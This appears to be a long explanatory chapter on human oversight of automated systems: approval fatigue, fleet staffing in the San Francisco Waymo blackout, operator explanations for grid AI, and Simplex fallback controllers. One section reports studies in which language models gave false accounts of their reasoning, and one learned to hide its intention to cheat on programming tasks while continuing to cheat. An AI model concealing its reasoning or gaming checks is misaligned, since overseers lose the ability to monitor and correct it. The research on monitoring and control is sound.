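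Fatigue explains only part of this result, since roughly five out of six testers approved the command even when they had seen few requests. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and may have assumed that commands run in a test environment couldn't do much harm. The company was using the study to justify a change in its product. In auto mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. This program blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people out but asks for more independent confirmation of the safety claims.

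The testers were in the loop. Their result probably overstates how well supervisors on the loop would perform, because those supervisors get no request that makes them look at a dangerous command.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to these users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate their work to an agent get less practice in the judgement they need to check it. They add that AI systems, unlike Bainbridge's plants, are often trained on users' reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training may therefore produce more confident summaries and make future errors harder to see.

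Their paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Much of its evidence on AI agents comes from developers' own accounts and short studies, which are better evidence for a loss of attention than for a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to read, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but they don't present a case of it happening.

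### Fan-out

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can handle with a ratio called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich set out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to put it right. Then

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT.

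If each drone flies unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can oversee ten drones, a fan-out of ten. The operator finishes with the tenth drone just as the first needs attention again.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves no time for drones that need help simultaneously or for an operator who has lost track of what a drone was doing. Missy Cummings and P. J. Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula in a 2008 paper on uncrewed aircraft:

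fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone waits an average of two minutes for its operator, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can oversee, drops from ten to four. In simulations, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them.

In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) point out that coordination also takes more effort as a fleet grows, because the drones' tasks can conflict. They want operators to be able to set goals for a whole group and still take over a single drone when necessary. Group commands reduce interaction time per drone, but a mistaken command affects every drone in the group.

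Better software raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time. Motional, a driverless car company, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, as its cars have become better at avoiding them. Remote staff at such a company get less practice because they answer fewer routine requests, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

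Fan-out is also useful only if someone can tell when neglect time has run out. A drone's low-battery alert makes this easy. The car in Tempe didn't detect that it was in trouble until it was too late, so its driver couldn't have used a fan-out ratio to decide when to look up.

### Queue load

If machines ask for help and a pool of staff answers, the simplest measure is queue load:

load = requests arriving per hour ÷ requests the staff can handle per hour.

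The backlog grows for as long as the load stays above one. Waymo stated in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The other inputs in this example, including the request rates in the table, are assumptions. If each request takes one minute, any member of staff can answer any request, and the whole fleet is on the road, the staff can handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle.

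| Assumed requests per vehicle per hour | Total per hour | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.36 | Someone is nearly always free |
| 1.33 | 3,990 | 0.95 | The average wait is about ten seconds |
| 3 | 9,000 | 2.14 | The backlog grows by 4,800 an hour |

The ten-second wait comes from the standard formula for a shared queue with random arrivals. With a single worker at the same load, the average wait would be 19 minutes. Sharing staff across a fleet is therefore very efficient, but it also means managers see little sign of strain until the load is almost one.

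After an hour at three requests per vehicle, a new request would join the queue behind 4,800 others and wait about 69 minutes. If the rate then fell back to 0.5, the staff would still need an hour and 47 minutes to clear the backlog.

One minute per request is probably too long. Waymo told the senator's office in a letter that an interaction lasts "only seconds" and that cars resolve most of their requests before anyone answers. At 15 seconds each, the staff could handle 5.6 requests per vehicle per hour. Counting the whole fleet also overstates demand, since some cars are always charging or under repair. But staff can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 people may be available for a given request. Outsiders can't work out the actual workload without Waymo's request rate, which it keeps secret.

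There are about 43 cars for each staff member. This works only because the staff answer questions instead of watching the cars. If one person tried to watch 43 cars equally, each would get about 1.4 seconds of attention a minute.

Chance alone would almost never overload this pool. If 3,000 cars make an average of 1,500 independent requests per hour, the hourly total typically varies by about 39, the square root of 1,500. A total of 4,200 would be 2,700 above the average, or about 70 times the typical variation. To overload the staff, something has to make many cars send requests at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause event.

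### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power failure that spread to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The failure knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

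Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own premises had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

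Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Together, the stops lasted at least 53 hours.

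*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters on their way to the substation had to move a Waymo car blocking the street. An ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m. met another disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5.43 p.m. dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline about a car keeping a fire crew from a burning building, and ten minutes later they were still on hold.

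Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening to report the effects of the backlog. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls in total, mostly on hold. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo later apologised at a city hearing and said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

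Waymo and the city disagree about the scale of the disruption. Waymo's representative told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city documented at least four such incidents and believes it missed others. The SFMTA concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, which would have disrupted traffic anyway.

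The simple queue calculation doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, 70 staff could have handled them all in under two hours. The requests must have been concentrated in a short period, taken longer to answer or far outnumbered the crossings, or fewer staff were available. Waymo hasn't published its staffing for that night. A company that plans with daily averages could conclude that it has plenty of staff and still have too few for the busiest hour.

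Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Each car followed a cautious rule that was sensible for one car but caused trouble when hundreds applied it together. Koopman and Missy Cummings, whose work on waiting time appears above, argued that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size (Roy, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). Koopman worried that an earthquake would have been much worse. It would also bring more emergency calls and could close the roads that crews would use to get around a stalled car.

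### Remedies

Practice is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that would be unsafe. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), participants noticed more automation failures after briefly returning to manual control, which supports the idea. But a simulator can only reproduce faults someone has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as set responses.

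A fleet operator needs to rehearse surges as well as single faults. The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises with city agencies to test them. In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company. A joint exercise after that emergency might have exposed the hotline's weakness six months before the blackout.

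Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the supervisor catches them, and giving supervisors who miss them a break or more training. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which could help supervisors notice them. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. However, planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and supervisors may learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

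Breaks and rotation are easier to introduce. May Mobility's letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Tesla gives its remote staff two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break in each shift. Under both schedules, staff work much longer between breaks than the half hour that Bainbridge mentioned. The comparison isn't exact, because these staff answer requests instead of watching a quiet screen. Breaks also don't shorten a queue that is already growing.

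Triage puts the most urgent requests first. If some staff were reserved for calls from emergency services, a dispatcher would not have to wait behind hundreds of requests from cars about traffic lights. Triage doesn't reduce the total load, so less urgent requests would wait longer.

Removing duplicate requests does reduce it. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there that context and cuts requests about dark signals. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in such requests. One decision for a region can replace hundreds of separate answers, but if it is wrong, hundreds of cars will act on the same mistake, so requiring a second person to confirm it would be reasonable. Waymo hasn't yet published results from a comparable blackout showing how well these changes work.

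An earlier alert could keep the backlog much smaller. In the worked example, the backlog grows by 80 requests a minute, so it would reach 800 after ten minutes and 4,400 after 55, roughly how long Waymo took to suspend service after requests rose. Suspending service doesn't clear the streets immediately. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

For people who supervise a single system, the equivalent of removing duplicates is to ask them less often and about more important things. Doctors and other primary care staff became about 30% less likely to accept a clinical computer system's reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit (Ancker et al., 2017). Anthropic found that its users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Users evidently read plans more critically, and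 they see a plan before any damage is done. However, most single actions are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

Making alerts more prominent is a weaker option. Merritt and colleagues warn that strong cues can improve performance briefly but narrow the operator's attention to whatever the cue highlights. An operator with 20 drones might respond promptly to a flashing battery warning but miss two other drones on a collision course.

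A company could instead keep enough staff for the surge. At the assumed three requests per vehicle per hour, 3,000 vehicles would need at least 150 people on duty instead of 70, while 70 people could support only 1,400 vehicles. The extra 80 people would have almost nothing to do on a normal day, so they would lose the practice they need to handle a surge. A better approach is probably to train other employees who can join the queue at short notice, and to start withdrawing cars before requests take up all of the staff's time.

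## What a system must explain to its operators

Even an operator with enough time and not too many systems to watch must judge whether the system is about to do the right thing. An operator explanation is the information that lets a person decide whether to intervene before the intervention window closes. An accurate explanation is useless if it takes ten minutes to read and the operator has only eight, and a short one may be no better if it omits the deadline.

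### Who the explanation is for

Suppose software that helps run a power grid cuts the output of a wind farm to relieve an overloaded line. The operator has a few minutes to decide whether to let the cut go ahead. The software's developer wants to know why it tends to cut wind farms' output rather than use other remedies, and can spend weeks comparing thousands of its decisions. The owner of the wind farm wants to know why this farm lost income and how to dispute the cut. If a blackout follows, an investigator needs to know which version of the software was running, what data it received and what was on the operator's screen.

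An explanation that helps a developer may be useless to an operator. Developers often use a list of how much each input contributed to a decision. If one wind sensor accounts for 40% of the software's choices, the developer may conclude that the software relies on it too heavily. The same figure doesn't help an operator decide whether to intervene during an overload.

In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues distinguish explanations that justify what a system did from displays that show the current state of the process. They suggest explaining the mechanics of a situation that stay the same, to build operators' understanding, and constantly updating the information that changes. For example, if operators learn in training that the software always tries to reroute power before it cuts anyone's output, the screen doesn't have to repeat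 this in an emergency.

### Three levels of transparency

The best-known account of what operators need comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted a theory of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. Their model divides the information an agent should provide into three levels:

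- **Level 1** covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- **Level 2** covers why, including its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
- **Level 3** covers what the agent expects to happen next, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

These levels are different kinds of information, so a higher number doesn't mean a better explanation. Chen and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, which are levels 1 and 3. Level 2 is most useful when the operator knows something the agent doesn't. If a grid agent reports that it is holding power in reserve for a football match that the operator knows is cancelled, the operator can tell it to drop that constraint.

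Chen and colleagues intend the model to help operators accept the agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, not to make them trust the agent more. They expect a good display to lower trust in an unreliable agent, because the operator can see how unreliable it is. They also list a less obvious failure, in which the operator correctly rejects bad advice but then makes a different mistake. Helping the operator spot a bad plan doesn't prevent this, because the operator still has to find a better one.

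### An overloaded power line

In this invented example, lightning disconnects one of two parallel power lines at 1.58 p.m., and its current shifts to the other, line 14. By 2 p.m. line 14 carries 108% of the current it can carry indefinitely. The metal is heating and expanding, so the line sags towards the ground, and a relay will disconnect it at 2.20. An AI system is authorized to open breakers at a nearby substation, which would send part of the current along another route. It is under human-on-the-loop control, so it will open the breakers unless the operator stops it.

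A poor message would be: "Congestion on line 14. Optimal remedial action selected. Confidence 92%." All of this may be true, but the operator can't tell what the system will do or when. The 92% could be the chance that the line is overloaded, that the action will work, or that no better action exists.

A useful message would contain the following.

| Part | What the message gives |
|---|---|
| Action | Open two breakers at Northfield substation at 2.08, which takes 3 minutes |
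| Reason | Line 13 disconnected at 1.58, and line 14 is now at 108% of its limit |
| Forecast | Line 14 falls to 91% by 2.11, and line 17 rises from 70% to 88% |
| Confidence | Line 14 stays below 100% until 4 p.m. in 46 of 50 simulated forecasts; in the other four, stronger wind takes it to 103% |
| Alternative | Cut the output of Easton wind farm by 60 megawatts, which takes 12 minutes |
| Deadline | Cancel or choose the alternative by 2.08; the relay disconnects line 14 at 2.20 |

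The action is level 1 information, the reason is level 2, and the forecast and confidence are level 3. The three-level model does not list the alternative and the deadline separately, but an operator who may have to overrule the system needs both.

To calculate the deadline, Mussi and colleagues use what grid engineers call the last time to decide:

last time to decide = time by which the action must take effect − time the action takes.

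This is 2.17 for the breakers and 2.08 for the wind farm. If the system gave 2.17 as the deadline, an operator who objected at 2.12 would be too late to use the wind farm. The message should therefore say when the operator loses the first option they might need. A real control room would set the deadline earlier still, in case the equipment responds slowly.

Suppose the operator knows that a maintenance crew is working at Northfield this afternoon, a fact missing from the system's data. Because the message names the substation, the operator can cancel the switching at 2.03 and cut the wind farm's output instead. The poor message would have given them no reason to object.

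The confidence figure is more useful in this version because the operator can see where it comes from and what happens in the four bad cases. The figure covers only the uncertainty represented in the 50 forecasts, such as changes in wind and demand. If the software has the wrong position for a breaker, all 50 forecasts contain the same error. The control room can test the figure over time by checking whether predictions made with 92% confidence come true about 92 times in 100.

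### What transparency does for performance

Much of the evidence for the three levels comes from experiments in which one person manages several uncrewed vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) describes one in which an agent recommended two plans for each mission, a first choice and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions, so a participant who always took its advice would have been right 62.5% of the time.

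Participants performed best when the display included all three levels of information. They more often accepted the agent's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, and their response times and workload did not increase.

The agent made mistakes in this experiment because its plan didn't account for outside information, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intent. Participants could compare the agent's reasons with what they knew and see what it had missed, like the operator who knew about the crew at Northfield. The results therefore support giving reasons to an operator with independent knowledge. They don't show what happens when the operator knows no more than the agent, or when the agent's reasons are false.

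*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, describes a later replication by Stowers and colleagues. Participants again did best with the most information, including information about uncertainty, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. The operator of line 14 could tolerate some delay, but the operator of the overheating reactor in the earlier example had only one minute to spare.

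In a second programme in the review, participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", participants were less complacent and chose better routes than when it gave none. In a third condition, the message also included the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", and participants did about as badly as those who received no reason. The researchers suspected that the extra detail was ambiguous. A reader might well take "1 hour" to mean how far away the fog was or how long it would last.

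RoboLeader's reasons helped only when participants had little other information. In a second experiment, where participants could see details of both routes, the reasons had no clear benefit and seemed to worsen the performance of people prone to complacency.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five such studies for the Australian defence department. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more sometimes reduced it, and the studies had conflicting results on which kinds of information increased trust. Only one study measured how well operators understood the situation.

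One response to these mixed results is to let operators decide how much they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automated advice more accurately when transparency was greater, but that letting them choose the level had no advantage over fixing it. Control room designers could reasonably start with a good fixed message and put the details behind a button, but they shouldn't expect the button to improve decisions.

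### When explanations persuade instead of inform

Explanations looked fairly safe in the vehicle experiments, provided they were short and clear, but research on everyday AI advice is less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined accuracy of human and AI.

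An average score can hide this effect. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, operators accept 80 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so they make 86 good decisions. With explanations, they accept 88 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so they make 90. The score improves, but twice as many harmful actions go ahead. If rejecting good advice costs £1,000 and accepting bad advice costs £100,000, the total loss rises from £410,000 to £802,000. Tests of explanations for safety-critical systems should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

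People accept weak explanations partly because checking them takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with five experiments and 731 participants. In the main task, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. In easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers, since tracing the maze themselves was hardly more work than checking the explanation. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's route quick to check. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money.

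This helps reconcile the two sets of results. The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study, such as highlighted words in a review, could make an answer look reasonable without giving people a quick way to prove it wrong. An operator told that line 17 will rise to 88% can simulate the switching and see whether it does. To check that an action is "optimal", the operator would have to repeat the entire search.

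The same pattern appears with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Visible contradictions can therefore help operators notice that an answer may be wrong, and software that edits out the contradictions to make a message read better removes that warning sign.

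All these tasks are simpler than running a grid, and the participants had little at stake. Trained operators may be more sceptical, but they also work under time pressure, which makes each check harder to fit in. Their training may therefore not protect them from a persuasive message.

### Assistants in grid control rooms

Two European grid companies, RTE and TenneT, have been working on how AI should present its advice to operators. RTE runs France's high-voltage grid, and TenneT runs the Dutch one and much of the German one.

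According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), when RTE's engineers expect a problem, they mostly search for a remedy by hand, drawing on experience, and test it in a simulator. Control rooms have added screens and applications, and operators now have dozens of screens but few recommendations about what to do. Renewable energy makes their work harder because power flows change more often and familiar remedies may stop working. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis carried out at TenneT, describes a similar problem there. When conditions differ from the forecast, operators have to piece together information from many separate systems.

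RTE proposes an interface it calls hypervision, which would organise the work into tasks, rank them and display the information that matters for each, instead of presenting every alarm and measurement. Like the alarm filter in the polymer plant, this software could hide a reading the operator needs, so the designs keep the underlying data accessible.

Marot and colleagues want operators to stay responsible for decisions and to understand them well enough to explain them to others. They also want operators to keep solving some problems by hand, citing Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. RTE later explored when an assistant should call for the operator's attention. In its 2021 competition *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust*, software agents ran a simulated grid and could send an alarm in advance when they had little confidence in their next actions. Each alarm drew on a limited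 budget representing the operator's attention, so an agent that sent alarms too often would soon be unable to send more.

TenneT's control room already has an AI tool, GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent overloads during the next 24 hours. Operators decide which recommendations to use, so they remain in the loop. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) write in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that the tool presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single fixed recommendation. They argue that this protects operators from relying on the tool too much or too little. This design is a sensible response to findings like those of Bansal and colleagues, because the evidence against an option gives the operator somewhere to start checking. A direct test would measure how often operators accept an option that the tool has wrongly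 ranked first.

Information in GridOptions flows only from the tool to the operator. Koster and colleagues want operators to be able to give it input too, for instance by setting one part of a plan and having the tool work out the rest. They based their designs on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked, and found that operators' needs depended on how far ahead they were looking.

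During an overload, the problem is clear and time is short, so an operator might ask only for remedies in one region that take less than five minutes, then choose a single plan. Several hours ahead, the operator has time to compare the cost and risk of several plans and arrange them in stages, so that actions can be added if conditions get worse. A day ahead, weather forecasts may differ on where the overload will be. A single confident recommendation would be misleading at that stage, and the operator needs to know how the forecasts differ and whether any plan works under more than one of them.

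An explanation can also go out of date. In Koster and colleagues' design for same-day planning, the software recalculates as new forecasts arrive and notifies the operator if the chosen plan becomes less effective. In the example, an operator who accepted the switching at 2 p.m. would want to know at 3 if the wind had strengthened and the 91% forecast no longer held. These are interface proposals, and trials are still needed to show whether operators make better decisions with them.

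### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. It can be fluent and accurate about the outside world without being faithful. Suppose a language model chooses Northfield substation because Northfield appears often in its training data, then writes that line 14 is overloaded and that switching at Northfield will relieve it. Both statements are true, but neither is the reason for the choice.

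The unfaithful explanation might not matter at 2 p.m., because the operator can confirm that the switching will work. But on another day, Northfield could be the wrong substation and the model could choose it again. An operator who believed the first explanation would have expected the model to choose a different substation once the facts changed. Unfaithful explanations therefore do the most damage when people use them to predict what a system will do next or to decide how much authority to give it.

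Language models can give false accounts of how they work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can affect the answer, which a later justification can't do. But it can still leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

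METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued later that year that these hints were too simple to be a fair test, since a model can use one without writing out any reasoning. When METR used hints that took several steps to exploit, the models nearly always wrote the steps down. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that a monitoring program detected more misbehaviour when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers. Written reasoning is therefore worth collecting, especially for long tasks, though a clean record doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

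Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In another experiment in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave out the intention and often went on cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. Results from older models may not apply to newer ones, so a control room that plans to rely on a model's written reasoning would have to repeat the tests with each new version.

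The reasoning behind one recommendation may also run to thousands of words, and an operator managing an overload has no time to read it. A separate program could scan it for signs of trouble and alert the operator, but the operator would need a reason to believe the alert.

### What operators can check for themselves

Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that justify an outcome after the event from explanations that provide testable evidence relevant to a decision. The useful message about line 14 is mostly the second kind. Its claims are about the grid, so an operator can check them without knowing how the AI reached them.

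**Measurements** come first, because the recommendation makes sense only if line 14 is overloaded. The operator can compare the current at the two ends of the line, which should be almost the same. If one meter shows 108% and the other 95%, the AI may be reacting to a faulty meter. This check works only if the AI doesn't control what the operator sees, so at least some readings should reach the control room without passing through the AI.

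The operator tests the forecast by opening the two Northfield breakers in the control room's own simulator and checking whether line 14 falls to about 91%. RTE's engineers already test remedies this way, so it requires no new skill. But if the simulator and the AI use the same incorrect map of the grid, their results will match and both be wrong.

**Margins** are the distances between predicted values and fixed limits. After the switching, line 17 would be at 88% of its limit, leaving a margin of 12 percentage points. Grid operators normally also require the grid to survive the loss of any one line or generator, so the operator should check what would happen if another line failed next. If that would push line 17 to 104%, the switching fixes the original problem but fails this requirement. Engineers set the limits in advance from the properties of the equipment, so the AI can't make a plan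 look safer by describing it differently.

**Logged actions** show whether the system did what it announced. A signal from the substation can confirm that both breakers opened at 2.08, and the meters will show by 2.11 whether the forecast was right. Al-Refai and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace. For the same reason, the substation's equipment, not the AI, should record what the breakers did. Operators can learn more about how far to trust the system's forecasts from several months of these records than from how well it writes.

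The operator can't check the AI's account of its own motives or its claim to have found the best possible remedy, but doesn't need either to decide. Conflicting evidence is more difficult, because if the meters disagree at 2.06, there may be no time to find out which is right. The operator then has to pick the option that would do the least harm if the explanation were false.

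## Falling back to a safe state

If two meters disagree and nobody has time to find out which is right, the system needs a safe state in which it can wait. The fallback is the simpler, trusted mode or controller that takes the system to that state. Stopping can itself cause an accident, even though it is the obvious fallback for many machines.

### When stopping is safe

Engineers have three main terms for how a system behaves after a fault:

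- A **fail-safe** system goes into a safe state.
- A **fail-operational** system carries on with its full job.
- A system with **graceful degradation** carries on with part of its job, or does it less well. Car engineers also call this fail-degraded.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that many papers on automated vehicles use terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them. Some authors call a car fail-operational if it keeps working just long enough to stop, while others expect it to continue normally, so anyone relying on the label needs to check how long the operation lasts.

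A parked train is already in its safe state and only has to stay there. Pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, so if the pipe breaks, the brakes come on. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its controls have to keep working, perhaps in a degraded form, until it lands. Shutting down a reactor is safe only if the cooling continues, because the fuel still gives off about 7% of its full-power heat just after the chain reaction stops and about 1% several hours later.

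Stolte and colleagues cite a textbook on real-time systems that describes a safe state as a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. A flight computer that detects its own fault and shuts down correctly may still leave the aircraft in danger.

The International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. Train brakes, for example, come on when a pipe bursts, but they can release again if air leaks out slowly over several hours. In 2013, firefighters shut down the engine supplying air to the brakes of an unattended oil train in Quebec. The crew had not set enough handbrakes, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

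NASA required the Space Shuttle to remain fully operational after one failure and safe after a second. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, an account of the Shuttle's electronics, explains why this led to four copies of much of the equipment. With three copies, the two that agree can outvote a faulty one. If one of those two then fails, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, so a fourth copy is needed.

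### The Simplex architecture

A cheaper approach uses a monitor to choose between two controllers: an untrusted one that performs well, and a simple one that performs modestly but that engineers can fully verify. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs for sorting a list. One is slow but verified, and the other is fast but may contain errors. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, remove or alter any. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

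A monitor can determine whether the trusted controller could keep a physical machine safe after a command, even though it usually can't tell whether the command is correct. A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can take over from there and keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 5 metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but its state isn't recoverable because ordinary brakes couldn't stop it in time.

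In each control cycle, the parts work in this order:

1. The trusted controller calculates a safe command and places it ready for use.
2. The untrusted controller proposes its own command.
3. The monitor works out which states the machine could reach before the next check if it used the proposed command.
4. If the trusted controller could recover from all of them, the monitor substitutes the proposed command. Otherwise, the safe command goes ahead.

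The system therefore switches to the trusted controller if, before the next check, it could reach a state from which that controller cannot recover. The order of the steps, which comes from *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017), means that the safe command is already in place if the untrusted controller freezes.

The monitor allows a wasteful or clumsy command as long as the machine stays recoverable, so Simplex guarantees a safety limit but not good performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for AI controllers because the aim is to restrict the controller's authority rather than to verify the controller.

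Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

The control barrier function described earlier adjusts a command gradually as the margin shrinks. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a Simplex monitor instead switches completely to a trusted controller. Switching is easier to analyse, but it can be abrupt. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that the trusted controller typically just halts the system. Aircraft designers would need one that can keep the aircraft flying.

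### How early the monitor must switch

Consider a car travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, towards a stationary obstacle. Its trusted controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the distance it needs is

v² ÷ 2a = 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres.

The monitor checks every half second, and the car can travel another 7.5 metres between checks, so the limit is 30 metres. If the monitor left the untrusted controller in charge at 29 metres, the car could be 21.5 metres from the obstacle at the next check, which is too close to stop.

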